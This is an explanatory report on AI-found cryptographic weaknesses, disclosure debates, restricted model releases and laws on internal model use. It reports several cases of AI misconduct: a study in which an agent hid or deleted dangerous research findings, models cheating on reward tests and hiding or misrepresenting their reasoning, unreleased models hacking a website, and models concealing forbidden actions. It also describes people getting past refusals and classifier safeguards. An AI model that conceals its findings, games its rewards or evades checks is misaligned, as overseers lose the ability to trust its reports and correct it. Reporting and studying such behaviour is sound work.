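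The move to these standards is urgent because spies can record encrypted traffic now and decrypt it later. The US National Security Agency (NSA) warned that adversaries are already doing this, in a notice quoted in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026). The mathematician Michele Mosca expressed the problem as an inequality. Let x be the number of years that data must stay secret, y the number of years it takes to replace the encryption, and z the number of years until someone can break the old encryption. If x + y > z, some data will become readable while it is still sensitive.

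Suppose data must stay secret for 10 years (x), switching to new encryption takes 5 years (y), and the current encryption can be broken in 12 years (z). Anything sent between the second year and the fifth is at risk. If a discovery cuts z to 2, the risk extends to messages recorded over the past eight years, which no later change of encryption can protect. An adaptation buffer, in which defenders prepare before a capability spreads, therefore helps less with encryption than with most technologies.

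### The lattice papers

On 16 November, Anthropic shared its lattice results with several members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), whose specialists assess reports of new attacks. Anthropic published four papers on 30 November, and CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) appeared the same day. According to *An AI-found attack on lattice cryptography* (2026), the results came from a version of Claude that Anthropic uses for internal research.

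NIST's standards use structured lattices, in which a short list of numbers generates each block of a much larger table. The structure keeps keys small. Until now the most practical attacks had essentially ignored it, as Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, explains, but Claude found a quantum algorithm that exploits it. The cost depends on the size of each block, n, and the number of blocks, k. Leaving out smaller factors, CIRG gives the number of steps as

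n^(poly(k) × log n),

where poly(k) is some polynomial in k.

If k stays fixed, the cost is *quasi-polynomial* in n, which means it grows faster than any fixed power of n but far more slowly than an exponential such as 2^n. With base-2 logarithms and poly(k) set to 1, doubling n from 256 to 512 raises the cost from 2^64 to 2^81, while 2^n would rise from 2^256 to 2^512.

Increasing the number of blocks, k, slows the attack much more, because the running time is exponential in poly(k). Scott Aaronson, a quantum computing theorist, called this the most important new information in the paper, in an update reproduced in *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms* (Tsai, 2026). ML-KEM and ML-DSA always use n = 256 and add blocks to increase security, so the attack scales worst with the parameter that these standards increase.

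CIRG estimated that even 2^1000 quantum operations, a number with 302 digits, would fall far short of breaking the smallest versions of either standard. The simplified formula gives only 2^64 for n = 256, so the blocks and the hidden constants must multiply the exponent more than fifteenfold. Older attacks on the same standards need far fewer operations, though still too many to be practical. Computer scientists call an algorithm like Claude's "galactic" because it would outperform other algorithms only on problems too large to arise in practice.

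The papers still undermine an assumption behind the standards. Anthropic said they lower its long-term confidence in structured lattices. Aaronson went further in *Now It Can Be Told* (2026), writing before the papers came out that some of the main forms of post-quantum encryption were not really post-quantum at all. In 2022, he had wondered why NIST did not accept larger keys in exchange for lattices with less structure. Ryan, writing for the security firm Trail of Bits, advised organisations already using the standards to do nothing for now, since changing keys in a hurry could cause more harm than the attack. Their positions are compatible because Aaronson was mostly writing about how the problem scales and Ryan about particular systems.

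CIRG expects someone to improve the attack soon, but does not know whether improvements will make real systems easier to break. The resources needed for quantum attacks have fallen before. In 2019 Craig Gidney and Martin Ekerå estimated that breaking a 2,048-bit RSA key would take 20 million imperfect quantum bits, and in 2025 Gidney reduced the estimate to under a million, a factor of about 2^4. To compete with the older attacks, the lattice algorithm's resource requirements would have to fall by a factor of at least 2^800. Better engineering won't achieve a reduction that large, but another mathematical idea might.

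Anthropic found no faster attack on mainstream lattice systems using ordinary computers, and no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices. CIRG counts this as meaningful evidence that unstructured lattices are secure. The strength of such evidence depends on how thorough the search was, so CIRG asked AI companies to publish what they tried, which systems resisted and how much effort they spent on each.

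It also recommended continuing the move to post-quantum encryption, because a quantum computer could break the older systems with far fewer resources. Where possible, designers should combine schemes based on different mathematics, so that an attacker has to break both. They should also make each scheme easy to replace.

### The undisclosed weaknesses

On 2 December the NSA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the Office of the National Cyber Director announced that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use". The agencies said they saw no "immediate and widespread threat". In a separate notice the same day, the NSA described a "significant threat" and told operators of classified and military systems to speed up their move to post-quantum encryption immediately. Paoletto reports in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US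 Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* that Amazon, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and Oracle joined Anthropic and OpenAI in supporting the faster move.

The two notices conflict less than they appear to. Reuters could not immediately reconcile them, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found* (2026), but in its notice the NSA counted the discoveries together with the existing danger from quantum computers. A threat can also be immediate without being widespread. The cryptography engineer Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, suggests that an attack might barely work today and be so expensive that few organisations could afford it.

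The agencies did not name the companies or say whether they meant the lattice papers. Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI clarified both points in a joint statement three days later.

| What the companies disclosed | What they withheld |
|---|---|
| Researchers at each company found weaknesses separately in recent months | The exact dates |
| The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed | Which algorithms have them |
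| They do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and have nothing to do with the lattice papers | How the attacks work |
| They are not an immediate threat to the public | How much computing power an attack needs |
| Both companies will finish changing their own encryption in the first half of 2027 | When, if ever, they will publish the methods |

The companies also said they had restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models, and were adding safeguards to stop models from helping people develop new attacks on widely used encryption. By 7 December, no further information had become public. *An AI-found attack on lattice cryptography* found no public record, as of 5 December, of anyone breaking encryption in real use. Experts consulted for Geller's (2026) *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* also saw no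 evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, but still advised businesses to change algorithms quickly.

### From rumour to confirmation

By late November many people outside Anthropic knew about the lattice result, and rumours of something worse were spreading. When readers of Aaronson's blog asked him what he knew, he answered that he had heard "meowing from the bag" and was almost certain there was a cat in it. He said he had also heard rumours of venomous snakes in the bag, which he could neither confirm nor dismiss.

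Charles Hoskinson, a cryptocurrency executive, then posted a *hash* of the lattice paper's title. A hash is a short fingerprint of a text, and nobody can feasibly work backwards from it to the text. Hoskinson wanted to keep the title secret but be able to prove later that he had known it. But a title is short enough to guess, and Michael DeBono used two AI models to try plausible titles until one matched the hash.

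| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| June | President Trump orders federal agencies to speed up the move to post-quantum encryption |
| 3 and 19 September | Engineers working with AI agents twice break the public record for factoring RSA numbers |
| 16 November | Anthropic shares the lattice results with members of CIRG |
| 23–29 November | Rumours spread, and Aaronson answers questions about them on his blog |
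| 30 November | Aaronson discusses the leaked title; Anthropic publishes the papers and CIRG its assessment |
| 1 December | Recht calls the rumours irresponsible |
| 2 December | The NSA, CISA and the National Cyber Director announce that AI companies have disclosed other discoveries |
| 3 December | British officials confirm an undisclosed discovery and say there is no immediate threat |
| 5 December | Anthropic and OpenAI acknowledge the discoveries |

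Recht had a good point about the lattice papers, since an attack is no reason to panic if it requires a computer that does not exist. But the people spreading rumours were right that the companies were holding something back. The day after Recht published his criticism, the government announced that the companies had disclosed discoveries affecting encryption in use. No public evidence supports the more alarming rumours.

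The secrecy also caused confusion. For three days, nobody outside a small circle could tell whether the government was warning about the lattice papers. Matishak and Martin (2026) reported in *Feds* on 2 December that this was unclear. Readers who wrongly assumed that it was would have thought lattice encryption was in danger and delayed adopting it, when the government wanted everyone to adopt it faster. The companies could have prevented this by adding one sentence to the government's announcement, without revealing anything about the weaknesses.

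### Guessing the weakness from the advice

In Bostrom's story of easy nukes, Szilard could not explain why his colleagues should stop their research without giving them the idea for the weapon. A government that warns people about weak encryption has the same difficulty, because naming the algorithms to abandon also shows attackers where to look.

Within hours, Valsorda tried to infer what the weakness was. The NSA had told operators to look for several kinds of encryption, including elliptic curves other than the large curves P-384 and P-521. It accepted P-384 and 3,072-bit RSA keys as stopgaps. From this, Valsorda concluded that the 256-bit curves that secure most web connections were "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". He also inferred that the attack runs on ordinary computers, because a new quantum algorithm would not be so urgent without progress in building quantum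 computers.

Hurst was less convinced by the same list, because earlier NSA guidance already specified P-384 and RSA keys of at least 3,072 bits. He would expect them in the new guidance with or without a discovery. Matishak and Martin add that the new guidance does not describe the smaller curves as broken, and that none of the listed methods has NSA approval for national security systems.

Hurst's objection is strong, because a list the agency would have published anyway is poor evidence of what it knows. Valsorda's one better clue is that the NSA now allows ML-KEM to be combined with a 256-bit curve, which he says contradicts all its previous recommendations. That shows the agency is in a hurry, but it doesn't identify the weakness. Matthew Prince, the chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, received a briefing and told people to assume that the problem covers anything using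 RSA or elliptic curves. He may just have been cautious, since quantum computers threaten both.

People acted on the hints anyway. Within hours of the government's warning, four Bitcoin wallets untouched since the currency's first year each moved 50 coins to newer kinds of address, according to a CoinDesk report that Tsai quotes. Bitcoin uses a 256-bit elliptic curve to prove that an owner has authorised a payment. If attackers read the advice as Valsorda did, they now know which mathematics to set their own AI systems to work on.

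### Coordinated disclosure for a mathematical flaw

Coordinated disclosure works well for ordinary software. The finder of a bug and the software's maker agree on a date, the maker releases a fix, and the finder then publishes the details. Google's security researchers normally allow 90 days. Without a deadline, the maker may put off the fix indefinitely.

No single company can repair a weakness in the mathematics of an encryption algorithm. Every website, bank, phone company and government office that uses the algorithm has to replace it, and some have built it into hardware that will stay in service for decades. Trump's June 2026 order gave federal agencies until 2035 to finish, but they must protect their most important systems by 2030 for key exchange and by 2031 for signatures.

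Anthropic and OpenAI, which know how serious the weaknesses are, plan to finish their own move to quantum-resistant encryption by the middle of 2027. Their haste is a useful signal to organisations that don't know how serious the weaknesses are. It also suggests that the government's schedule, which predates the December announcements, is too slow. New equipment for national security systems has to meet the NSA's post-quantum requirements from 1 January 2027, a deadline that *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) connects with the advisory. Replacing old equipment will take much longer.

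In September 2026, people using AI agents twice broke the public record for factoring an RSA challenge number, which had stood at 829 bits since 2020. Eric Lu of the company Cognition reached 862 bits on 3 September with its AI agent Devin. Sixteen days later, Stephen Weis of Anthropic reached 896 bits with Claude, as PostQuantum.com reported in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026). The agents adapted existing open-source software to graphics chips and ran it on idle machines, but discovered no new mathematics.

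Because the method was public, anyone could estimate the danger to other keys. The cost of the fastest published way to factor n on an ordinary computer grows roughly as

exp(1.92 × (ln n)^(1/3) × (ln ln n)^(2/3)).

By this formula, breaking a 1,024-bit key takes about 30 times as much work as breaking an 896-bit one, so Weis warned that many organisations with large numbers of graphics chips could now do it. Breaking a 2,048-bit key takes about 35 billion times as much work as breaking an 896-bit one, so the records gave owners of 2,048-bit keys little cause for concern. Owners of elliptic-curve keys cannot calculate their risk from the undisclosed weaknesses in this way.

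### When to publish

Aaronson wrote that he did not understand why Anthropic had not released the lattice papers once the rumours started, since there was no imminent danger. The fortnight's delay allowed CIRG to publish its assessment on the same day as the papers. Without that assessment, many readers would have had only the title, which sounds alarming to anyone who knows that NIST's standards use module lattices. But defenders could do nothing else with the time, because nobody had an attack to defend against. Aaronson was probably right that Anthropic should have published as soon as the rumours spread.

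The companies have a better case for withholding the other weaknesses. They argue that finding flaws early gives defenders time to act, and defenders can switch to the post-quantum standards, which already exist and do not share the flaws. If an attack is expensive but feasible, publishing the method would help criminals and spies immediately, but most organisations would need years to respond.

Their own argument also implies that the secrecy will be useful only for a limited time. They point out that American laboratories are not the only ones, and they cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who wrote that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Two companies had already found weaknesses separately within a few months. The companies have not said whether they found the same ones, but if capable models tend to reach such results at about the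 same time, a third laboratory may soon do so too.

Secrets of this kind used to last longer. In 1974 IBM researchers designing an American encryption standard discovered a powerful method of attack. They strengthened the standard against it and, after consulting the NSA, kept the method secret. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published the same method around 1990. The roughly sixteen years of secrecy did little harm to users because IBM had already built in the defence. In 2026 a defence exists, but most organisations have yet to install it, and no one can count on a new attack staying secret for that long.

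Even a distant publication date would give slow organisations a reason to finish and assure outsiders that they could eventually check the companies' account. CIRG could examine the lattice attack and explain why it was harmless, but for the undisclosed weaknesses the public has only the word of the two companies and the officials they consulted.

### One government learned first

The NSA has the conflicting jobs of protecting American government communications and breaking into foreign ones. A secret weakness in encryption used worldwide helps with the second job until other countries fix it.

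The agency has faced this choice before. For years it used a flaw in Microsoft Windows for spying instead of reporting it. Thieves stole and published the agency's tools, and in 2017 attackers used the flaw to spread WannaCry, a program that locked computers around the world and disrupted British hospitals. A government that keeps weaknesses secret can therefore contribute to damage it doesn't intend.

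Wang (2026), in *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?*, suspects that the NSA already knew about the new weakness. The agency dropped the 256-bit curve P-256 from its list of approved algorithms in 2015, and Wang suggests that it kept quiet to preserve its ability to read other people's traffic until AI could rediscover the attack. There is no direct evidence for this. The agency might have preferred larger curves for their wider safety margin, and Wang's theory also depends on Valsorda's guess about elliptic curves.

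Still, the objection to telling one government first does not depend on Wang's theory. The Rupture Brief complains that knowledge of where the internet's encryption fails is becoming the private property of two companies and the officials they consult. Billions of people outside the United States use the same encryption, and their governments had no say in when to reveal the problem. British officials confirmed the discovery on 3 December, so at least one ally knew something, but it is not public when they learned of it or how much they knew. However, the US government urged everyone to switch to unaffected standards, which is hard to reconcile with a plan to exploit the weaknesses for long.

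Telling more governments or experts would have raised the risk of a leak. In a hypothetical example, if 20 people know a secret and each has a 5 per cent chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64 per cent. The title of the lattice paper leaked within a fortnight. But a few cryptographers from several countries would be enough to check the companies' claims. Letting them say publicly whether the danger was as limited as the companies claimed would add much more trust than risk.

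The NSA tried once before to see cryptography research before it was published. In 1977 one of its employees warned an engineering society that publishing such work might violate export law, and the inventors of RSA temporarily stopped mailing out their paper. The government also imposed a secrecy order on an invention by the computer scientist George Davida, but withdrew it after protests. The NSA's director, Bobby Inman, then sought a compromise. In 1981 a committee of academics and officials recommended that researchers voluntarily send papers to the agency before publishing them. The agency could request changes but not enforce them. Davida, who sat on the committee, dissented.

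Open research flourished anyway, and it produced much of the encryption that later made online banking and shopping possible. Because the system was voluntary, it could delay particular papers but not hold back the whole field. Researchers could still publish if they wanted to, and the many outside the United States had no reason to ask the NSA.

The 2026 arrangement is also voluntary, as far as outsiders know, but it may prove more effective. Two companies with the most capable models can withhold more than scattered professors could, and they have good reasons to stay on friendly terms with the government. In 1980 the NSA mainly worried that foreigners would learn to protect their messages. The case for delaying disclosure is stronger when a method could break everyone's messages. Such a method is also more valuable to a spy agency, so outsiders have more reason to want an independent check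 on how long the delay lasts and who uses the method in the meantime.

### AI agents that bury dangerous findings

A disclosure rule works only if somebody learns of the discovery. As AI agents do more research on their own, a company may depend on them to report what they find. In November 2026 Kezin, hronir and Chua tested what agents do when their research leads to a dangerous finding. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 left the finding out of 93 per cent of its reports. In 57 per cent of episodes it deleted the result without reporting it. Other models behaved differently, so concealment isn't inevitable, and a developer could presumably train agents to avoid it.

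Deleting a dangerous result keeps it away from careless users, but it also leaves defenders unaware of a weakness that another laboratory's model may find the following month. If an agent had deleted its findings about the encryption weaknesses, the two companies might have had nothing to report to the government, and nobody would have known there was a reason to hurry.

An agent that hides its findings also makes a decision that people have argued over since the 1970s, without giving anyone a chance to object. Developers could instead train agents to leave a dangerous result out of an ordinary report and send it to a named person with the authority to decide. They could also keep experiment records that the agent cannot erase, so that people could detect a missing result. However, these records would contain dangerous findings, and anyone who stole them would not need an AI model to obtain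 those findings.

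## AI models withheld or given only to selected users

Anthropic and OpenAI could keep the encryption weaknesses secret because few people had access to the models that found them. A developer that wants to keep such discoveries away from attackers has to decide who may use the model, as well as which findings to publish. In a *restricted release*, the developer gives access only to users it has approved. In a *staged release*, it starts with a few users and adds more as its safeguards improve. Either way, a private company exercises central control, since it sets the rules for access, judges the applicants and can later revoke their access.

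In 2019 OpenAI released GPT-2, an early text generator, in stages over nine months because it worried about automated spam and fake news. The model turned out to be harmless, but Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos*, considers the caution reasonable because OpenAI did not yet know what such a model would do. In 2026 Anthropic had a much more specific reason for holding a model back.

### Claude Mythos Preview

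On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. Mythos Preview is a general-purpose model whose skill at programming also makes it very good at hacking. It could find flaws that a program's makers did not know about and write code to exploit them, mostly without human help. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), it found thousands of serious flaws within a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times.

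Most of this evidence comes from Anthropic, which benefits from making its product look impressive. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier called the project a "fantastic PR move" and denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. Two results in Anthropic's May update to *Project Glasswing* (2026) count against the second claim. Britain's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated cyberattacks. Mozilla used it to find and fix 271 flaws in version 150 of the Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with Anthropic's previous best model. The Firefox comparison is rough, because the two versions contain different code and Mozilla may have searched harder the second time.

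Anthropic restricted the model voluntarily. It says in the model's system card, a technical report on its abilities and risks, that its safety policy did not require it to withhold the model. Anthropic wanted to give defenders a head start. In June, it expected many other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months.

### Who got access

Project Glasswing began with eleven partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic also admitted more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It offered up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

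In June it added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water and healthcare. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), each new organisation had to meet Anthropic's security requirements and have software that could cause a catastrophe if successfully attacked. Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

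This was a sensible way to choose, because repairing widely used software protects people who will never have access to the model, but it also favoured large companies. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to Anthropic's models through their cloud services, so Anthropic was choosing among its own business partners. This doesn't prove favouritism, since the same three companies run much of the world's computing. But Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent two months lobbying for access. A security firm's ability to compete now depends partly on whether an AI developer gives it access.

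Anthropic wrote in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. Under the misuse formula, giving access to that many users would remove most of the safety gained by keeping the group small. The programme would then have to rely on vetting and monitoring to make each user less likely to cause harm.

### What defenders repaired

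By late May, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, but far fewer had fixes. Anthropic (2026) publishes running totals for open-source software, whose code anyone can read and volunteers often maintain.

| Stage, as of 2 November 2026 | Number of findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
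| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Patched | 629 |

Maintainers had therefore patched about one in eight of the reported flaws. The count leaves out the partners' repairs to their own software. It also includes 3,225 reports that Anthropic sent without outside review, some of which may be false alarms. Still, 94 per cent of the findings the outside firms reviewed were real, so false alarms are unlikely to account for most of the unpatched reports. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic in the spring to send reports more slowly because they could not keep up.

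Companies repairing their own code did much better. In three weeks, customers used Claude Opus 4.7, a publicly available model, to patch more than 2,100 flaws. Open-source software therefore mainly lacked people to check and install repairs, and a head start with a stronger model does not solve that by itself. The unrepaired flaws were also a good reason to keep the stronger model away from attackers for longer.

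Outsiders have had trouble checking the figures. About five months into the project, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compared Anthropic's headline count of 421 patches with its detailed ledger, which listed only 202. Among the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers rated, Claude rated 91.5 per cent high or critical in severity, while the maintainers agreed on only 51.3 per cent. Maintainers had already fixed 18 of the flaws before Anthropic reported them. Garrity works for VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws, and he still considers AI very useful for finding them.

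The ledger lists a hash of each finding, but until Anthropic reveals the details, outsiders have to trust its assessment of how serious the finding is, which was Schneier's main complaint.

### From a closed model to a public one

The public had to wait nine weeks for a model of this class, until Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, the restricted successor to Mythos Preview, but different safeguards. Smaller AI systems called *classifiers* screen requests to Fable 5 and pass risky ones about hacking or biology to a weaker model.

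| Date in 2026 | Who could use the models |
|---|---|
| 24 February | Anthropic's staff start using an early Mythos Preview |
| 7 April | The first outside organisations, about 50 in all |
| 2 June | About 150 more organisations, once they meet the security requirements |
| 9 June | The public gets Fable 5; selected partners get Mythos 5 |
| 12 June | All customers lose Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after a government order |
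| 26 June – 1 July | Some American organisations regain Mythos 5, then everyone regains Fable 5 |
| 21 August | Business customers can have Mythos 5 scan their code |
| 6 October | Security professionals, including individuals, can apply for Mythos models |

On 2 June Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had safeguards strong enough for a general release. It released Fable 5 a week later. By then, Anthropic, two governments and private testers had spent thousands of hours trying to break the safeguards. But outsiders had no published standard for judging whether they were good enough, and Anthropic made that decision itself.

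The model without those safeguards is still restricted in December. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* offers the latest version only to vetted users, while the public can use Fable 5.2, which again uses the same underlying model.

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out three tiers of access for which security professionals can apply. *Defense Access* covers work such as analysing malicious software. Individuals can get it, usually within two days, by proving who they are and describing their work. *Red Team Access* is for organisations that test systems by attacking them with the owner's permission, and allows up to 75 users per organisation. *Specialized Access* covers tests of systems such as power grids and transfers between banks, and allows up to 25 users per organisation. Anthropic reviews applications for this tier together with the American government. Anthropic can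 withdraw access "in our sole discretion" if it sees a breach of its policies. Rejected applicants may reapply after seven days, but Anthropic again makes the decision.

Some customers can benefit from Mythos without controlling it. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes a service in which the model scans a customer's code and returns a list of flaws with suggested repairs. The customer cannot tell the model to write an attack. This spreads the benefit more widely than the risk, provided Anthropic can make sure customers own the code they submit, because a list of unrepaired flaws in somebody else's software could help an attacker.

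### OpenAI's trusted access

OpenAI gave access to more people than Anthropic did from the start. Its Trusted Access for Cyber programme, which began in early 2026, verifies users and gives more powerful tools to those who pass stricter checks. In April, the highest tier gained access to GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model that refuses fewer security tasks. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasts OpenAI's approach with Anthropic's much smaller group of users at the time. OpenAI also gave the model to the American and British government testing bodies to evaluate its abilities and safeguards.

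At first, Anthropic selected organisations by how much damage a flaw in their software could do, whereas OpenAI considered who the user was and what the work was for. OpenAI's approach can include skilled researchers without a well-known employer, but it relies more on identity checks, which cannot reveal what someone intends to do or stop a thief from using an honest person's account. By October, Anthropic was using a similar tiered system, with stricter login requirements to make stolen accounts less useful.

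In August OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6-Cyber with two levels of access. Daybreak Blue is for defensive work such as reviewing code and checking patches, while Daybreak Red also allows some offensive work, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber*. Many defenders had complained that the leading models refused legitimate requests. A few days before the launch, OpenAI had delayed its next model, Astra, because the model's hacking abilities reached a critical level in safety tests. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports both decisions. OpenAI has since released Astra to the public.

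### Models that employees think are too dangerous to release

In *AI employees sound alarm*, published by the news site Axios on 24 November, Mills (2026) reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe the companies can safely release their most powerful internal models. The report drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates. They said the unreleased models are far more powerful than the public ones and have been difficult, if not impossible, to control in internal tests.

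The sources gave two main reasons. First, developers train models by rewarding them for passing tests, and more capable models are better at earning the reward by cheating, sometimes by getting around safety measures. Second, researchers have relied on reading the reasoning a model writes before it acts, but the most advanced models sometimes hide or misrepresent that reasoning.

According to some sources, researchers can solve these problems, while others call for the companies to stop training new models. Some see a solution in keeping the strongest models inside the companies permanently and giving outsiders only products built on them, though this is debated. Employees said they feared executives would put profits ahead of safety.

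An OpenAI spokesperson answered that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that the company might hold back even to its own disadvantage, and that it had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security. The spokesperson added that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

The sources are anonymous, and two dozen people cannot show how common these fears are among thousands of employees. Their account is more credible because senior people have said similar things publicly. In September, Anthropic's head of alignment wrote that development was quickly becoming too fast for the company to keep safe.

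Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview because of what users might do with it. The employees are also worried about what a model might do by itself, and limiting the number of users protects much less against that. Mills notes that unreleased models hacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models.

### Little scrutiny of use inside the company

A company that withholds a model from the public can still use it. Anthropic's employees had Mythos Preview for six weeks before the public announcement, and Anthropic described it in a risk report as "used heavily" for coding and generating data. *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* (Toh, 2026), written for the Brennan Center, a legal institute in New York, argues that safeguards must cover risky non-public uses as well as public releases. In *When it Comes to AI, What We Don't Know Can Hurt Us* (2025), the computer scientist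 Yoshua Bengio and the AI governance researcher Charlotte Stix had already called private development inside AI companies a serious threat to society.

A model might damage the company's own systems or corrupt its research. The company could also misuse the model. Giving defenders time to fix flaws before a model is released also gives whoever holds the model time to exploit them. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic could in theory have used the flaws Mythos found to attack others, though there is no public sign that it did.

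Anthropic can reply that it checked the model before trusting it. The company spent 24 hours reviewing whether the model might cause damage before giving it to staff widely, its first review of this kind. Outside groups, including government bodies, also tested the model. Anthropic then published a long system card, even though most people couldn't buy the model. It judged the risk from the model acting against the company's wishes to be very low, though higher than for earlier models. It also disclosed rare cases in which its models took clearly forbidden actions, and even rarer ones in which they seemed to hide what they had done.

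These disclosures are useful, but Anthropic itself did the review that preceded internal use and decided what to publish. It promised to show some outside reviewers the passages it had removed from its risk report and ask them whether the removals were justified. That would help, although METR's experience with Anthropic's data on AI research shows that a company can still keep a lot from the public after an outside review.

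Releasing the model to everyone would not solve the problem either, because a model that is dangerous when a few thousand employees can use it would usually be more dangerous when millions of strangers can. The objection therefore supports supervising internal use much more than it supports open release.

### When the government puts pressure on a developer

Governments that supervise AI developers can also misuse their power over them. On 12 June, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5, the American government ordered it to bar foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company could not check its users' nationality quickly, so it shut off both models for all customers. The order did not explain the security concern behind it in detail, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive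 to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

Amazon researchers had found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to find software flaws. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Weaker models, including a Chinese one, found the same flaws when Anthropic repeated the tests. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the government's testers considered both the old and the new safeguards extremely strong.

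The government lifted the controls on 30 June. By then Anthropic had trained a classifier that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time, but also blocked harmless programming requests more often. Anthropic had also promised officials earlier access to its most advanced models, staff to help with testing, a share of its computing power and advance copies of its reports on misuse. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with American interests (Fortune, 2026).

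Most of the public details come from Anthropic, and officials may have known something they did not share. Even so, this was a poor way to make the decision, because the government did not have to publish a standard or show that the model was more dangerous than its competitors. A company losing customers every day has a strong reason to accept whatever terms will end the order, and a dispute that lasts 18 days may end before a court can rule.

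Juan Londoño (2026), who writes for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warns in *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* that the government's power to punish AI companies has few clear limits and puts constitutionally protected expression at risk. Londoño considers limits on the government as urgent as limits on the companies. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a law that sets a fair, transparent process based on technical facts. Such a law could require officials to give reasons and let a court quickly review those reasons, while still allowing a short emergency ban.

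Even without a ban, American officials now help decide who gets the most powerful tools. For example, a European power company that wants Specialized Access has to pass a review that involves the US government.

### Laws that reach internal use

California has the most direct law on developers' internal use of AI models. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model used internally escapes their oversight. They must also regularly send summaries of their assessments of internal use to the state and report serious safety incidents within 15 days. But they do not need permission to use a model, and the law does not require an independent inspection first. A similar law in New York takes effect on 1 January 2027.

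The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers that don't. These duties apply to models on the European market, and the Act exempts research and testing done before a model reaches that market. A model that an American company uses only for its own research may therefore fall outside the Act, though this is harder to argue if the model is essential to a service the company sells to Europeans.

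Anthropic has promised to help develop a shared, voluntary testing standard at the US federal level. Export controls, by contrast, are compulsory, and the order of 12 June shows that they can apply to a company's own staff. It barred Anthropic's foreign employees from using the models, however carefully they worked, but did not limit what their American colleagues could do with them.

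## Downloadable AI models and the attempts to restrict them

The order of 12 June took effect quickly because Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone. No company or government could do that to GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released the same month, because anyone could download it and keep a copy. Most of the strongest open-weight models now come from China. American politicians and lawyers are debating how to restrict them, while supporters of openness see them as protection against a few companies controlling the technology.

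### Why nobody can recall a published model

A model's weights are a very large file of numbers. Anyone with the file and enough computing power can run the model without contacting the developer, who cannot delete other people's copies. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai acknowledged in August that it could not control how people used or modified its next model, GLM-5.3, once the weights were public.

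Most safeguards on closed models, such as classifiers and bans on particular users, depend on the developer's control of access. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), explains that a developer permanently loses these safeguards when it publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine what the model does. The developer can still train the model to refuse harmful requests before publishing it, but those refusals also depend on the weights, which anyone with a copy can change.

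DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese model, occasionally refused a hacking task, but AISI's testers got past the refusals by asking again a few times.

Users are more likely to keep safeguards that protect them. NIST, whose Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models for the American government, found that GLM-5.2 would help develop attacks but might resist hijacking by outsiders better than other Chinese open models do. A business that uses the model as an agent has good reason to keep that protection, while an attacker would want to remove the model's refusals.

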